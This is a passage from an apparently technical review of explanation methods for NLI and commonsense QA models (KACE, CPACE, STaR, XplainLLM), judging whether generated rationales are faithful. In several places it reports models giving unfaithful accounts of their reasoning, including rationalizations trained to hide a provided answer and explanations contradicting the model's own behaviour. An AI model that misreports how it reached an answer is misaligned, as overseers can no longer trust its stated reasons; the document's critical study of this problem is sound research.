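A third possibility is that BERT received explanations only in training. Chen and colleagues describe this use of explanations as data augmentation, and BERT's score of 92.2% with human explanations fits that reading. Those explanations nearly always reveal the label, so BERT should have scored much higher if it had received them at test time. If it received them only in training, the explanation for a test example could not have affected BERT's answer to that example.

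### Why a good contrast can still be unfaithful

Chen and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations provide "more faithful information" than "why A" explanations, but none of their experiments measures faithfulness. The raters judged how informative the explanations were, and a classifier's accuracy does not show why it chose an answer.

The design gives little support for the claim either. KACE uses the classifier only to check that an edited pair gets the desired label. The marker picks out words that people would highlight for a given label, not words that influenced the classifier. The example in *LIREx* shows why these can differ. The premise has a man standing on a motorbike and the hypothesis has a man sitting in a car. "Sitting" and "car" are each enough to justify "contradiction", but a classifier might rely on either, both or neither, so an annotator's choice between them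 is no evidence about the classifier.

The "why" generator then produces the kind of explanation people write to support a label, and it can do so even when the label is wrong. Zhao and Vydiswaran give an example in which the premise is that a man is playing the drums and the hypothesis is that he is playing a musical instrument. The explanation generated for the wrong label, "contradiction", is that a man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument. To prevent this, Zhao and Vydiswaran hid the label from their own generator, leaving it only the marked phrases to work from. KACE puts the label back into the generator's input. It also adds facts from ConceptNet, which may prevent false claims about drums but contain no information about the classifier.

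As with CAGE, it is uncertain whether BERT uses the explanations, because it also reads the original input. Kumar and Talukdar, who designed NILE, had seen this problem and proposed changing the explanations and checking whether the answer changes. They also warned that a classifier may learn to recognize each label's typical phrasing without following the content, so they trained theirs to prefer the right explanation over explanations with the same phrasing from other examples. Chen and colleagues report no similar test or training for KACE.

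The counterfactual example is the part of KACE most likely to be faithful. If f labels the original pair "contradiction" and the edited pair "neutral", then the edit changes f's label, whatever GPT-2 writes afterwards. (KACE searches for the edit from outside the model. Asking a model to propose its own edit would also test how well it can predict its own outputs.) But the two sentences about clay and canvas do not mention the edit, and the ablation suggests that the explanations are nearly as useful without it.

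### What external knowledge adds

In KACE's own ablation, external knowledge was the most useful component. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (Schuff, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readers judge explanations to be better when models use such knowledge. The study did not include KACE, but it did include several models that draw on ConceptNet. One adds phrases from COMET, a language model trained to complete ConceptNet facts. Another uses numerical representations of ConceptNet's concepts to guide which words in the premise and hypothesis the model links.

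The models' scores on BLEU, an automatic metric, ranged widely, from 18.8 for the COMET model to 29.0 for WT5-11B, a much larger language model. The COMET model scored slightly below the same model without added knowledge. The researchers also recruited 290 crowdworkers, discarded the 31% of responses that took under five minutes, and collected 500 ratings per model on each of four questions. Half of the 100 test pairs required a lot of outside knowledge, and the other half required little.

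The ratings barely distinguished the models. The only significant differences in rated correctness were between an ensemble that included GPT-2 and two of the simpler models. No pair of models differed significantly on whether the explanation included the necessary common sense. Even the human explanations from e-SNLI ranked in the lower half on all four questions. KACE's two-point lead in a much smaller study is therefore weak evidence of the quality of its explanations.

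External knowledge may also make explanations more consistent. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) searched for inputs that lead a model to contradict its own explanations. They turned an explanation, such as "A dirt bike is a motorbike", into contradictory statements by adding "not", swapping in an antonym or replacing a noun. For each statement, a second model generated a hypothesis likely to elicit it. The attack succeeded if the original model, given the new hypothesis, produced one of the contradictory statements.

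WT5-base, a version of the language model T5, contradicted itself when given a premise about a man riding a dirt bike. It labelled "A man is on a motorbike" as entailment, explaining that a dirt bike is a motorbike, but labelled "The man is riding a motorbike" as contradiction, explaining that a dirt bike is not a motorbike. The attack found at least one pair of contradictory explanations for 12.9% of e-SNLI test items with WT5-base and 3.1% with NILE. With CAGE, it found them for 0.4% of the version 1.0 questions.

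Jang and colleagues then added ConceptNet facts to the models' inputs. The rates fell to 11.5% for WT5-base, 2.4% for NILE and 0.1% for CAGE, though the drop for WT5-base was not statistically significant by this measure. When its input included the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, WT5-base labelled both hypotheses as entailment and gave both the same explanation. Some added facts were irrelevant, such as the fact in the same input that air has oxygen. ConceptNet also contained errors, and the researchers had to exclude entries that listed "man" and "people" as opposites of "person".

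When a model contradicts itself, it has either reached at least one of its answers in a faulty way or misreported how it reached them. A consistent model can have the same faults. For example, its explanations could correctly state every time that dirt bikes are motorbikes, while the model chose its labels on some other basis, such as the number of words the two sentences share. ConceptNet can correct what an explanation says about dirt bikes, but it contains no information about how the model chose its label.

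### CPACE: the contrast before the answer

*Distinguish Before Answer* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same lead author, introduced CPACE, which generates the explanation before the answer and so removes the uncertainty about labels. CPACE handles multiple-choice questions, including those in CommonsenseQA. It picks out the concepts in a question and its options, then retrieves ConceptNet facts and dictionary definitions for them. BART-base, a small language model, uses these to write a passage on how the options differ, without being given a correct or predicted answer. A larger model receives that passage and chooses an answer. The method no longer uses counterfactual examples.

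With ALBERT as the answering model, CPACE's explanations raised accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development set from 73.8% to 85.2%, but the retrieved facts and definitions alone raised it to 84.2%. The explanations had a larger advantage over the facts with the stronger DeBERTaV3, whose accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.1% with the facts and to 87.9% with the explanations. An ensemble of five models reached 89.8% on the test set, slightly above the human score of 88.9%.

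Five students rated 100 of the explanations, which scored 80.3% for relevance, but 54.6% for containing factual evidence and 53.4% for helping to distinguish the options. The explanations raised accuracy by several points even though they often failed to provide a useful contrast. They may have supplied facts that ALBERT lacks, or revealed BART's guess at the answer. Human explanations raised ALBERT's accuracy to 96.9%, but these came from ECQA, where every explanation begins with the correct option.

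As with CAGE, the explanation can affect the answer, but Chen and colleagues measured only its effect on accuracy across the dataset, not whether it determined any single answer. Their subtitle, "Generating Contrastive Explanation as Knowledge", is accurate because the explanation serves primarily as additional input for the answering model and only secondarily as an explanation for a reader.

### Finding the contrast inside the classifier

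Jacovi and colleagues object to a 2018 method for explaining image classifiers because it relies on a separate explanation model and on human descriptions. They see "no guarantee" that its explanations relate to the classifier's reasoning. Their own approach computes the contrast from the classifier itself, without a separate explanation model. Their objection also applies to KACE, which cites the 2018 method as a predecessor.

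Just before its last layer, a classifier represents the input as a vector, h. The last layer has a vector of weights for each label, w_A for the chosen label and w_B for the alternative, and it computes each label's score by multiplying its weights with h. The difference between the two weight vectors is

u = w_A − w_B

The classifier prefers A to B exactly when u·h is greater than zero. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both scores, so it makes no difference to the choice. To remove it, the researchers project h onto u:

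h′ = (u·h / u·u) u

What remains is the information the last layer uses to choose between A and B. They then mask a word in the input, or remove a concept such as gender from h, and measure how far the balance between the two labels shifts:

δ = p_A / (p_A + p_B) − q_A / (q_A + q_B)

Here p and q are the label probabilities before and after the change. Suppose a classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.6 and "neutral" 0.3, and masking one word changes these to 0.3 and 0.5. Contradiction's share of their combined probability falls from 0.67 to 0.38, so δ is 0.29. The word therefore favored "contradiction" over "neutral". The same word might have no effect on the choice between "contradiction" and "entailment".

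Jacovi and colleagues applied this to a RoBERTa-large model trained on MultiNLI, a dataset like SNLI with more varied text. Earlier work had shown that such models tend to answer "entailment" when all the main words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. The new measure showed that this word overlap favours entailment over neutral but has little effect on the choice between entailment and contradiction. Removing the information about overlap gave a δ of 0.433 for entailment against neutral and 0.006 for entailment against contradiction.

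They also rewrote hypotheses to include a negation without changing the meaning. This shifted the model towards "contradiction", mostly away from "entailment" (0.195) and much less from "neutral" (0.051). The same bias could affect KACE. When it turns entailment into contradiction, "no" is one of the ten words it inserts most often. If f changes its label only because "no" was added, the faithful explanation is the presence of that word, but a generator trained on human explanations would give a reason based on the meaning of the sentences.

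In another test, a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies. Gender had its largest effect on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney", with a δ of 0.804. In the dataset, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. A person asked to justify the label "paralegal" would point to the duties in the biography, and a model trained on such justifications would learn to do the same.

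The researchers tested their method on a case where they knew the right explanation. They added marker words for particular labels to the training data, trained a model on it, and confirmed that the method ranked those words and the matching alternatives highest. Chen and colleagues have no comparable check for KACE.

The method examines only the classifier's last layer, so it can miss information that the classifier used earlier but no longer represents there. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this happened with negation. Removing that concept from h gave inconclusive results, so they rewrote the hypotheses by hand. The method also compares only two labels at a time, and a researcher has to choose which words or concepts to test. It gives a number for each, which a reader still has to interpret.

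*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) addresses how to choose concepts for explaining image classifiers. It replaces the projection with the difference between the two classes' scores and divides that difference among visual concepts extracted by an algorithm. The comparison still comes from the classifier's own scores and doesn't use a text generator trained on human explanations.

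## STaR: keeping the rationales that reach the correct answer

CAGE and KACE learned to explain from thousands of human explanations. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) starts with about ten, and the model writes the rest of its training text. The same model also chooses the answer, so STaR avoids CAGE's problem, in which one model writes the explanation and a separate classifier may not use it.

Zelikman and colleagues wanted models to reason in writing without the cost of collecting human rationales. Showing a model a few worked examples in its prompt avoided this cost but usually gave lower accuracy than training the model on a large set of answers. Such sets were common, but few included rationales. STaR uses the known answers to decide which of the model's own rationales to train on.

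### The training loop

The method needs a pretrained model, a set of questions with known answers, and a prompt containing a few questions with rationales and answers. Each round has five steps.

1. The model reads the prompt and a training question, then writes a rationale and an answer. It does this for every question.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and keeps the rationale if they match. This is the answer filter.
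3. Where the model failed, the program marks the correct option in the question and the model tries again. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization. The program keeps the new rationale if it ends in the marked answer.
4. The program removes the mark from the saved example, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the saved examples. The resulting model starts the next round.

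Each round of training starts from the original model to avoid overfitting, and training stops when accuracy no longer improves. Without the third step, the model would learn nothing from the questions it got wrong, and progress would end once it stopped solving new ones.

The rationalization prompt includes examples in which the correct answer is marked. One asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "CORRECT" printed beside "grocery cart". The rationale below it says that a grocery cart makes the most sense for holding grocery items, and does not mention the mark. The model therefore sees examples that give a reason based on the question and leave out the hint.

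### The filter as a reward

A model that writes a rationale r before its answer y to a question x gives that answer with probability

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

where the sum covers every rationale the model could write. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximate way to maximize

J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the known answer to question i and ŷᵢ is the model's answer. The indicator 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 if they match and 0 if they do not, and E is the average over the rationales and answers the model might produce. J is therefore the number of training questions the model can expect to get right. To increase J, training follows its gradient:

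∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The last factor is the change to the model that would make this rationale, r̂ᵢ, and this answer more probable. The indicator multiplies that change by 1 or 0, which has the same effect as the answer filter keeping or discarding the example. STaR only approximates this gradient, because it uses the model's most probable output for each question instead of random samples, and takes several training steps on the same batch.

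The indicator depends only on whether the final answer is correct. If it is, training makes every word of the rationale more probable, including any faulty reasoning. Training favors good reasoning only to the extent that it makes the correct answer more likely.

This is why Zichen Chen and colleagues' label for STaR, "self-checker", does not fit. Zelikman and colleagues assume only that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones, which could be true even if many of the rationales they keep are bad. The check also happens only during training, because it needs a known answer to compare with the model's. When the trained model answers a new question, the reader sees its rationale unfiltered.

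The STaR paper suggests a variant that would come closer to self-checking. The model would answer each question several times, and its most common answer would replace the known one. The program would still compare only the answers, not the rationales.

### Accuracy and human rankings

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

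| | CommonsenseQA, development set | GSM8K, test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompted for answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-J, prompted for rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, trained on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3, trained on answers only | 73.0 | – |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR made GPT-J almost as accurate as GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. Without rationalization, STaR beat training on answers alone by 8.8 points, although it used only 69.7% of the training questions. This gain depended on including the worked examples in the fine-tuning text. When the researchers left them out, STaR without rationalization scored 60.9%, barely above the 60.0% for answers alone.

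Rationalization added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but only 0.6 on GSM8K, where it supplied rationales for just 0.5% of the training problems.

Zelikman and colleagues also trained GPT-J to add two numbers of up to five digits by writing out each column and its carry. Before training, the model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and after one round it got 32%. After 16 rounds, its accuracy across all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the written steps.

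The researchers had crowdworkers compare rationales for 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR training. Each of the 20 crowdworkers took ten questions and ranked three rationales per question by how well they justified the correct answer. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR-trained model's rationale above the original model's (p = 0.039) and 74% more likely to rank it above the human explanation from CoS-E (p < 0.001).

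The second result reflects the quality of CoS-E's human explanations more than the quality of STaR's rationales. For a question about where fungus grows, the human explanation was the stray sentence about rivers and valleys. Zelikman and colleagues do not claim that their model explains as well as people do.

Some of STaR's rationales in this test were odd. For a question about what ships in a storm have done if the sun comes out, the dataset's answer is "bottom out". The trained model wrote that the sun is a source of energy and concluded "bottom out", so the answer filter would keep that rationale.

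### Right answers by luck

In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues collect faulty rationales that end in the correct answer. In one question, a squirrel has run up to its home, and the model must answer what the small dog is likely to be barking up. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, and therefore the answer is "tree". In another, a singer catches his foot on a wire. The model wrote that the answer must be something that would make him stumble, and then answered "stumble".

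Suppose a model tries 1,000 questions with five options each. It reasons soundly on 400 and gets them right. On the other 600, it guesses at random and writes an unsound rationale for its guess. About 120 of those guesses will be correct, so the filter keeps about 520 rationales, of which about 23% are unsound.

If each question has only two options, about 300 guesses will be correct, and 43% of the 700 rationales kept will be unsound, even though the model reasons as well as before. Shortcuts have a similar effect. If the model chose the option most similar in meaning to the question, which works about 30% of the time on CommonsenseQA, 180 unsound rationales would be kept, or 31% of the total kept.

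A guess almost never gives the right answer to an open-ended sum, and Zelikman and colleagues found that a mistake in the written steps nearly always led to a wrong total. They acknowledge that yes-or-no tasks produce many poor rationales and call filtering them out an open problem. Even in mathematics, some errors passed the filter. When the model's solution to a GSM8K problem was much shorter than the reference solution, the model had typically reached the right number by accident.

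The STaR experiments also indicate that training on correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning does harm. As an alternative to rationalization, the researchers sampled with more randomness, which gives the model more chances to reach the right answer. This produced more such answers, and the trained models did worse than STaR without rationalization. On addition, the written steps became nonsense and learning stalled.

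*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) reports a similar problem on logic questions, where guesses often succeed. Training on every rationale that reached the right answer did not meaningfully improve the model. When a tool restricted the model to valid deductions, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 72% to 80% in one round. Some correct answers were still lucky guesses, because the model would make a few valid deductions and then guess.

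### Reasoning backwards from the answer

Rationalization adds rationales that the model wrote after being given the correct answer as a hint. In the final round on CommonsenseQA, GPT-J answered 78.2% of the training questions correctly without the hint. With it, the model produced rationales for another 8.5%, or about 39% of the questions it had failed. In the five-option version of the invented example, the model fails 480 questions, so a hint that worked equally often would add about 187 rationales. The training set would then contain 400 sound rationales, 120 that reached the correct answer by luck and 187 written with the answer already given, with nothing to distinguish them.

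Some of the 187 might be sound. Zelikman and colleagues print ten randomly chosen rationalizations that GPT-J wrote before any fine-tuning. In one, it gave the reasonable explanation that dogs communicate by barking. Three of the ten give no reason for the answer. Asked what would easily hide a snake, GPT-J restated the question and added that the answer is "thick forest". In another, it wrote that a state's capital is in its capital city and concluded that a courthouse is in the "center of town". The researchers thought some of the rationalizations looked more like filling in a template than reasoning, but judged them about as good as the rationales GPT-J wrote without a hint.

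Later results with rationalization vary. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which trains models on their own solutions to problems, reports that in preliminary experiments rationalization substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning. *See, Think, Learn* (2025) still uses the technique, extending it to questions about images and to the contrast that KACE was meant to provide. When the model has answered a question correctly, it is prompted with the correct answer and explains why each of the other options is wrong. The training examples leave that answer out. Like STaR, the method takes a correct answer as a sign of understanding, in this case of both the image and the question.

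In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), researchers asked a model to explain correct classifications of security detections. The model often wrote that the answer was provided, so the correct answer was "malicious". The researchers then wrote a more detailed prompt and used a language model as a judge to keep only rationalizations that read like independent analysis.

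Removing explanations that disclosed the hint makes sense for raising accuracy, because "the answer was provided" is useless on a new case. But that sentence accurately described how the model reached its answer. By keeping explanations that concealed the hint, the judge favoured plausibility at the expense of faithfulness. The model also learns to conceal the hint from STaR's grocery cart example.

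### How often the reasoning was faulty

Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, measured how often correct answers come with faulty reasoning. They gave Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, which require combining several facts. GPT-4 judged each rationale for factual accuracy and logic, using supporting facts supplied with the question. Llama-2 answered 59% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4 accepted the rationale for only 19% of the correct answers.

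Guessing alone would not produce such a low figure. If Llama-2 had reasoned soundly on some questions and guessed yes or no at random on the rest, a score of 59% would mean sound reasoning on 18% of questions and lucky guesses on 41%, so about 31% of its correct answers would have had good rationales. GPT-4 may have been too strict, but when the researchers examined 100 of the StrategyQA rationales it had rejected, they found errors in all but three. Llama-2 may also have known or associated enough to do better than chance while writing something irrelevant. In 46 of the 100, the only faults were logical, such as relying on irrelevant facts.

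The 19% comes from a small, old model on a task where guessing succeeds half the time, so we can't assume the same rate for current models. It does show that the 43% in the invented example was not pessimistic for a two-option task.

Kawabata and Sugawara then tested what a model learns from such data. They trained verifiers, which are models that score candidate solutions so that a system can choose the best. Each test question had five candidates, of which one had the correct answer and a valid rationale, two had the correct answer and an invalid rationale, and two had a wrong answer and an invalid rationale. As the researchers replaced training rationales selected only for reaching the correct answer with ones GPT-4 had approved, the verifiers chose the candidate with the valid rationale more often. They chose a correct answer about as often as before, so a test that counted only answers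 would have missed the improvement.

The researchers developed REPS (Rationale Enhancement through Pairwise Selection) to get better training data without GPT-4. Llama-2 writes eight solutions that pass the answer filter, then compares their rationales in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. It judges each pair five times, alternating the order to reduce position bias, and the majority decides. The winning rationale becomes a positive example for the verifier. REPS can be called a self-checking method because the model judges its own rationales.

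With REPS, the verifier picked the valid candidate on 39.0% of StrategyQA questions, up from 30.1%, and on 53.1% of a set of science questions, up from 38.9%. On DROP, which requires arithmetic about a passage, the share rose only from 36.0% to 40.9%. The researchers say the gain was smaller because bad reasoning rarely leads to a correct answer on DROP. When they used the verifiers to choose among ordinary solutions, accuracy rose by at most 2.4 points.

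As Kawabata and Sugawara increased the number of candidates and comparisons, the verifiers became worse at finding valid rationales, and the winning rationales became longer. Llama-2 was apparently biased toward long rationales, and each extra comparison was another chance for that bias to determine the winner.

Faulty solutions can pass an answer filter in mathematics too. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, found that about 34% of a 4-billion-parameter model's GSM8K solutions with correct answers failed automatic checks on their steps. Training on all the solutions with correct answers raised accuracy from 80.5% to a peak of 86.6%, before it fell to 85.8% in the fifth round. Training only on those that also passed the checks raised it to 91.0%. The 34% is only a rough measure of bad reasoning, because the checks rely on simple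 text patterns. They can reject a sound solution that reuses a word for a different quantity, and they accept solutions in which up to a fifth of the arithmetic steps are wrong.

### Rationales and calibration

If a model learns from lucky rationales, it might also become too sure of itself. Researchers test this by measuring calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

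ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, accₘ is the share of that group the model got right, and confₘ is the model's average confidence in that group's answers. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.3.

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without rationales. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, with up to ten attempts allowed, and the researchers kept those that led to the correct answer. To measure confidence, they had the trained model answer each question ten times and counted how often it gave its most common answer.

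Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. They raised it by more than 40 points on all four mathematics tasks but lowered it by 9.2 points on a task of recognizing duplicate questions. When the researchers repeated the training on three tasks with meaningless tokens in place of the rationales, the loss of accuracy disappeared. This suggests that the loss came from the content of the rationales and not simply from the extra text before the answer.

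They also examined 100 questions that the model trained with rationales got wrong and the model trained without them got right. The rationale was illogical in 57 cases, and the answer conflicted with the rationale before it in only two. The rationale and the answer therefore usually agreed. This could happen if bad reasoning led the model to the wrong answer, but also if the model wrote the rationale to fit an answer it was already likely to give.

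Calibration was better with rationales than without them on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks where rationales helped most, the average ECE was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with rationales. Zhu and colleagues suggest that answer-only training keeps increasing the model's confidence in answers it already gets right, whereas a long rationale gives it much more to learn than a single letter or number.

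Their study does not show whether lucky rationales are harmful, because every rationale had passed the answer filter. In a small quality check, GPT-4o rated all but one of 360 rationales helpful for reaching the correct answer, but a rationale can help in this sense just by leaking the answer.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that STaR makes models overconfident because they train only on their successes and never learn to recognize wrong answers. In their method, EpiCaR, the model trains on its correct solutions, as in STaR, but also learns to say whether each of its solutions, including the incorrect ones, has the right answer. The researchers measure confidence by asking the model whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". The table shows the ECE (lower is better) on MATH, a set of competition problems.

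| | Before training | After STaR | After EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

STaR made calibration much worse for one model, Qwen-3-4B, and changed it little for the other five, so these figures do not support Yeom and colleagues' claim that STaR "consistently incurs a calibration cost". On GSM8K, the ECE of Qwen-3-4B improved from 0.364 to 0.099. STaR changed the accuracy of the three Llama models by less than 0.2 points, so they are a weak test of what successful STaR training does to confidence.

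EpiCaR's calibration was better than STaR's for the four larger models and worse for the two smallest. EpiCaR also trains the model to check its own solutions, but the training labels come from the answer filter. A solution that reaches the correct answer by luck is labeled "yes", so the model learns to approve it. Even from perfect calibration, a reader could learn only how often to expect a correct answer, not whether the rationale explains it.

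The two studies are compatible because Zhu and colleagues compare training on rationales with training on answers alone, while Yeom and colleagues compare models before and after STaR. Neither study supports a general claim that training on filtered rationales makes a model less reliable.

### What STaR was built to do

STaR was meant to make small models more accurate without human rationales, and it did. Much of this criticism instead judges it by how well its rationales explain answers to readers. A rationale can help a model reach an answer without being a good explanation for a reader, as Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge about rationales that merely restate the question.

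STaR also has an advantage over explanations written after the answer. In the formula for p(y | x), the answer depends on both the question and the rationale, so a different rationale can lead to a different answer. When the model could not have answered directly, training rewards rationales that help it find the answer. Addition is the clearest case, because the model can use each carry it writes down when it adds the next column.

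That pressure disappears on questions the model can already answer. If the answer would be the same whatever the rationale said, J would also be the same, so training would not favor an accurate account over an invented one. CommonsenseQA probably has many such questions, since GPT-J trained on answers alone gets 60% of the dataset right.

Zelikman and colleagues warn that STaR will amplify any bias that helps to answer the training questions, and that rationalization makes this worse. But they were encouraged that the model's explanations seemed to ignore gender when it was irrelevant. Asked where a woman might store her sunglasses, the model wrote that sunglasses go in purses and chose "purse", without mentioning the woman's gender. Gender may have played no part, or the word "woman" may have made "purse" more likely and the rationale left this out. Replacing "woman" with "man" and asking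 again would help to tell which.

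## XplainLLM: explanations drawn from a knowledge graph

In XplainLLM, as in CAGE and KACE, a separate model writes the explanation, whereas a model trained with STaR writes its own. Zichen Chen and colleagues still tried to base the text on something they could measure inside the answering system. They attached a second network, which processes concepts from ConceptNet, to the language model and recorded which concepts this network weighted most heavily. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then turned the list of concepts into an explanation.

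Largely the same team had already built most of this system for *LMExplainer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used it with RoBERTa-large and Llama-2-7B. XplainLLM kept RoBERTa-large, replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3-8B, and turned the output into a dataset with about one explanation per CommonsenseQA question for each model.

### From the question to the answer

One of the questions is what parents tell a child to do on the weekend. The options are "study", "begin school", "go out to play", "row boat" and "clean room".

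The program looks up the concepts from the question and options in ConceptNet and retrieves everything within two links of them. ConceptNet has 799,273 concepts and about 2.5 million links, so this can be a lot of material. To prune it, the language model encodes each concept together with the question and options, and a small network converts the encoding into a relevance score. The program keeps the 200 highest-scoring concepts and the links between them.

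A graph attention network then processes what is left. It represents each concept as a list of numbers, which it updates in five rounds using information from neighbouring concepts. An attention weight sets how much each neighbour contributes. For concept i and its neighbour j, the weight is

αᵢⱼ = exp(a(hᵢ, hⱼ)) / Σₗ exp(a(hᵢ, hₗ))

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two concepts' current numbers, a is a scoring function the network learns, and the sum covers all of i's neighbours. If a concept has three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1, so they are shares of the information a concept takes in.

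The system combines the result with the language model's own representation of the question to choose an answer:

P(a | q) ∝ exp( MLP(H_LM, h_K, α_K) )

Here a is an answer option, not the scoring function above. H_LM is the language model's representation, h_K contains the concepts' numbers after the last round, and α_K contains the attention weights from that round. The MLP, a small neural network, gives each option a score, and the program scales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For the weekend question, the system chose "clean room", but the correct answer in the dataset is "go out to play".

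### From concepts to prose

The program ranks the concepts by attention and passes the top five to GPT. For the weekend question, these were "place baseball", "asleep", "subway", "ups" and "mentors". GPT also receives the question, the options and the system's answer, with an instruction to explain why each concept supports that answer. GPT wrote that baseball suggests activities that require tidying up afterwards, that the subway could symbolize daily routines, and that "ups" might relate to picking things up.

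An attention weight doesn't show whether a concept counted for or against an answer. "Place baseball" may have made "go out to play" more likely, in which case the system chose "clean room" despite it. GPT had no way to determine this, and it was prompted only for reasons in favour.

GPT then writes the "why-not-choose" text from the "why-choose" text and the remaining options, with no new information about how the system scored those options. In this case, it rejected "go out to play" as unrelated to the model's emphasis on tidiness. But GPT had introduced tidiness itself, and the highest-ranked concept was about baseball. The formula gives every option a score, so Chen and colleagues could have looked for what separated "clean room" from "go out to play", much as Jacovi and colleagues did with a classifier's last layer.

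In another example, John has trouble expressing affection, and the system correctly answers that Lucy felt he was "unfeeling". The top concepts were "enraged", "delay", "abiogenesis" (the origin of life from nonliving matter), "sneerer" and "helpable". GPT wrote that these seem unrelated at first, then connected three of them to the answer but did not explain "delay" or "abiogenesis".

The list may be right even if it contains strange concepts, because training rewards the network for correct answers, not for using concepts the way a person would. If "abiogenesis" did affect the answer, a faithful explanation would have to include it.

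Human reviewers then checked all the explanations and sent any they found inaccurate back to GPT for rewriting. They could catch false statements about the world but could not observe how the system had reached its answer. The review therefore favours explanations that make sense to people, and might remove an accurate description of a strange process.

XplainLLM is a predict-then-explain method because GPT writes the explanation after the system has answered, though the concepts the explanation is based on may have affected the answer.

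### Which model the explanation is about

The language model and the graph network produce the answer together. In the LMExplainer paper, Chen and colleagues report how adding the graph network changed accuracy (in percent) on a split of CommonsenseQA commonly used in this line of work.

| | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large alone | 74.28 | 70.19 |
| RoBERTa-large with the graph network | 77.97 | 77.31 |
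| Llama-2-7B alone | 81.49 | 78.24 |
| Llama-2-7B with the graph network | 82.88 | 77.36 |

With RoBERTa-large, the test score rose by 7.12 points, so the combined system must have answered at least 7% of the test questions differently from RoBERTa-large alone. An explanation of the combined system's answer therefore may not hold for RoBERTa-large by itself.

With Llama-2-7B, accuracy hardly changed. The gains and losses may have cancelled out, or the system may have made little use of the graph, in which case the concepts that received the most attention had little to do with its answers. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison for Llama-3-8B, the larger of the two models in XplainLLM.

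The best argument for XplainLLM is that its concepts come from a component that takes part in the prediction, whereas KACE's key phrases come from a separate model that learned what people would highlight. Changing h_K or α_K can change the answer, and judging by the same table, the graph did change some of RoBERTa-large's answers. Anyone who uses the combined system also needs an explanation of that system, not of RoBERTa-large alone.

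This makes the list of concepts a reasonable starting point for a faithful explanation, but it does not show that any particular concept mattered to a particular answer, because the MLP also receives H_LM and may be able to answer from that alone. An obvious test would be to delete the top five concepts, rerun the system, and compare the effect with that of deleting five others at random. Neither the LMExplainer paper nor the XplainLLM paper reports such a test.

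Research on similar systems gives reason to doubt that the meaning of the concepts matters much. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) altered knowledge graphs so that their content and structure differed greatly from the originals, yet models using them performed about as well as before. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a very simple network that counts features of the graph outperformed all the existing graph modules on CommonsenseQA, and concluded that those modules may do little more than count.

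Neither study tested XplainLLM, although LMExplainer took its graph network from QA-GNN, a 2021 system of the same kind. If XplainLLM's network also mostly counts links, a faithful explanation of the answer "clean room" might be that it had more links to the question than the other options did, and would not mention tidiness or routines.

### The dispute over attention

XplainLLM also assumes that the concepts with the most attention matter most. Researchers have argued about this assumption since 2019, mainly for models that attend to words.

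In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. One network classified a film review as negative and gave a high attention weight to "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". The researchers then found a very different set of weights, emphasizing "was", that produced nearly the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting the attended words is misleading.

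They also compared attention with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed. On film reviews, the rank correlation with that measure was about 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.14 or less. Agreement was much higher in simpler networks that process each word separately.

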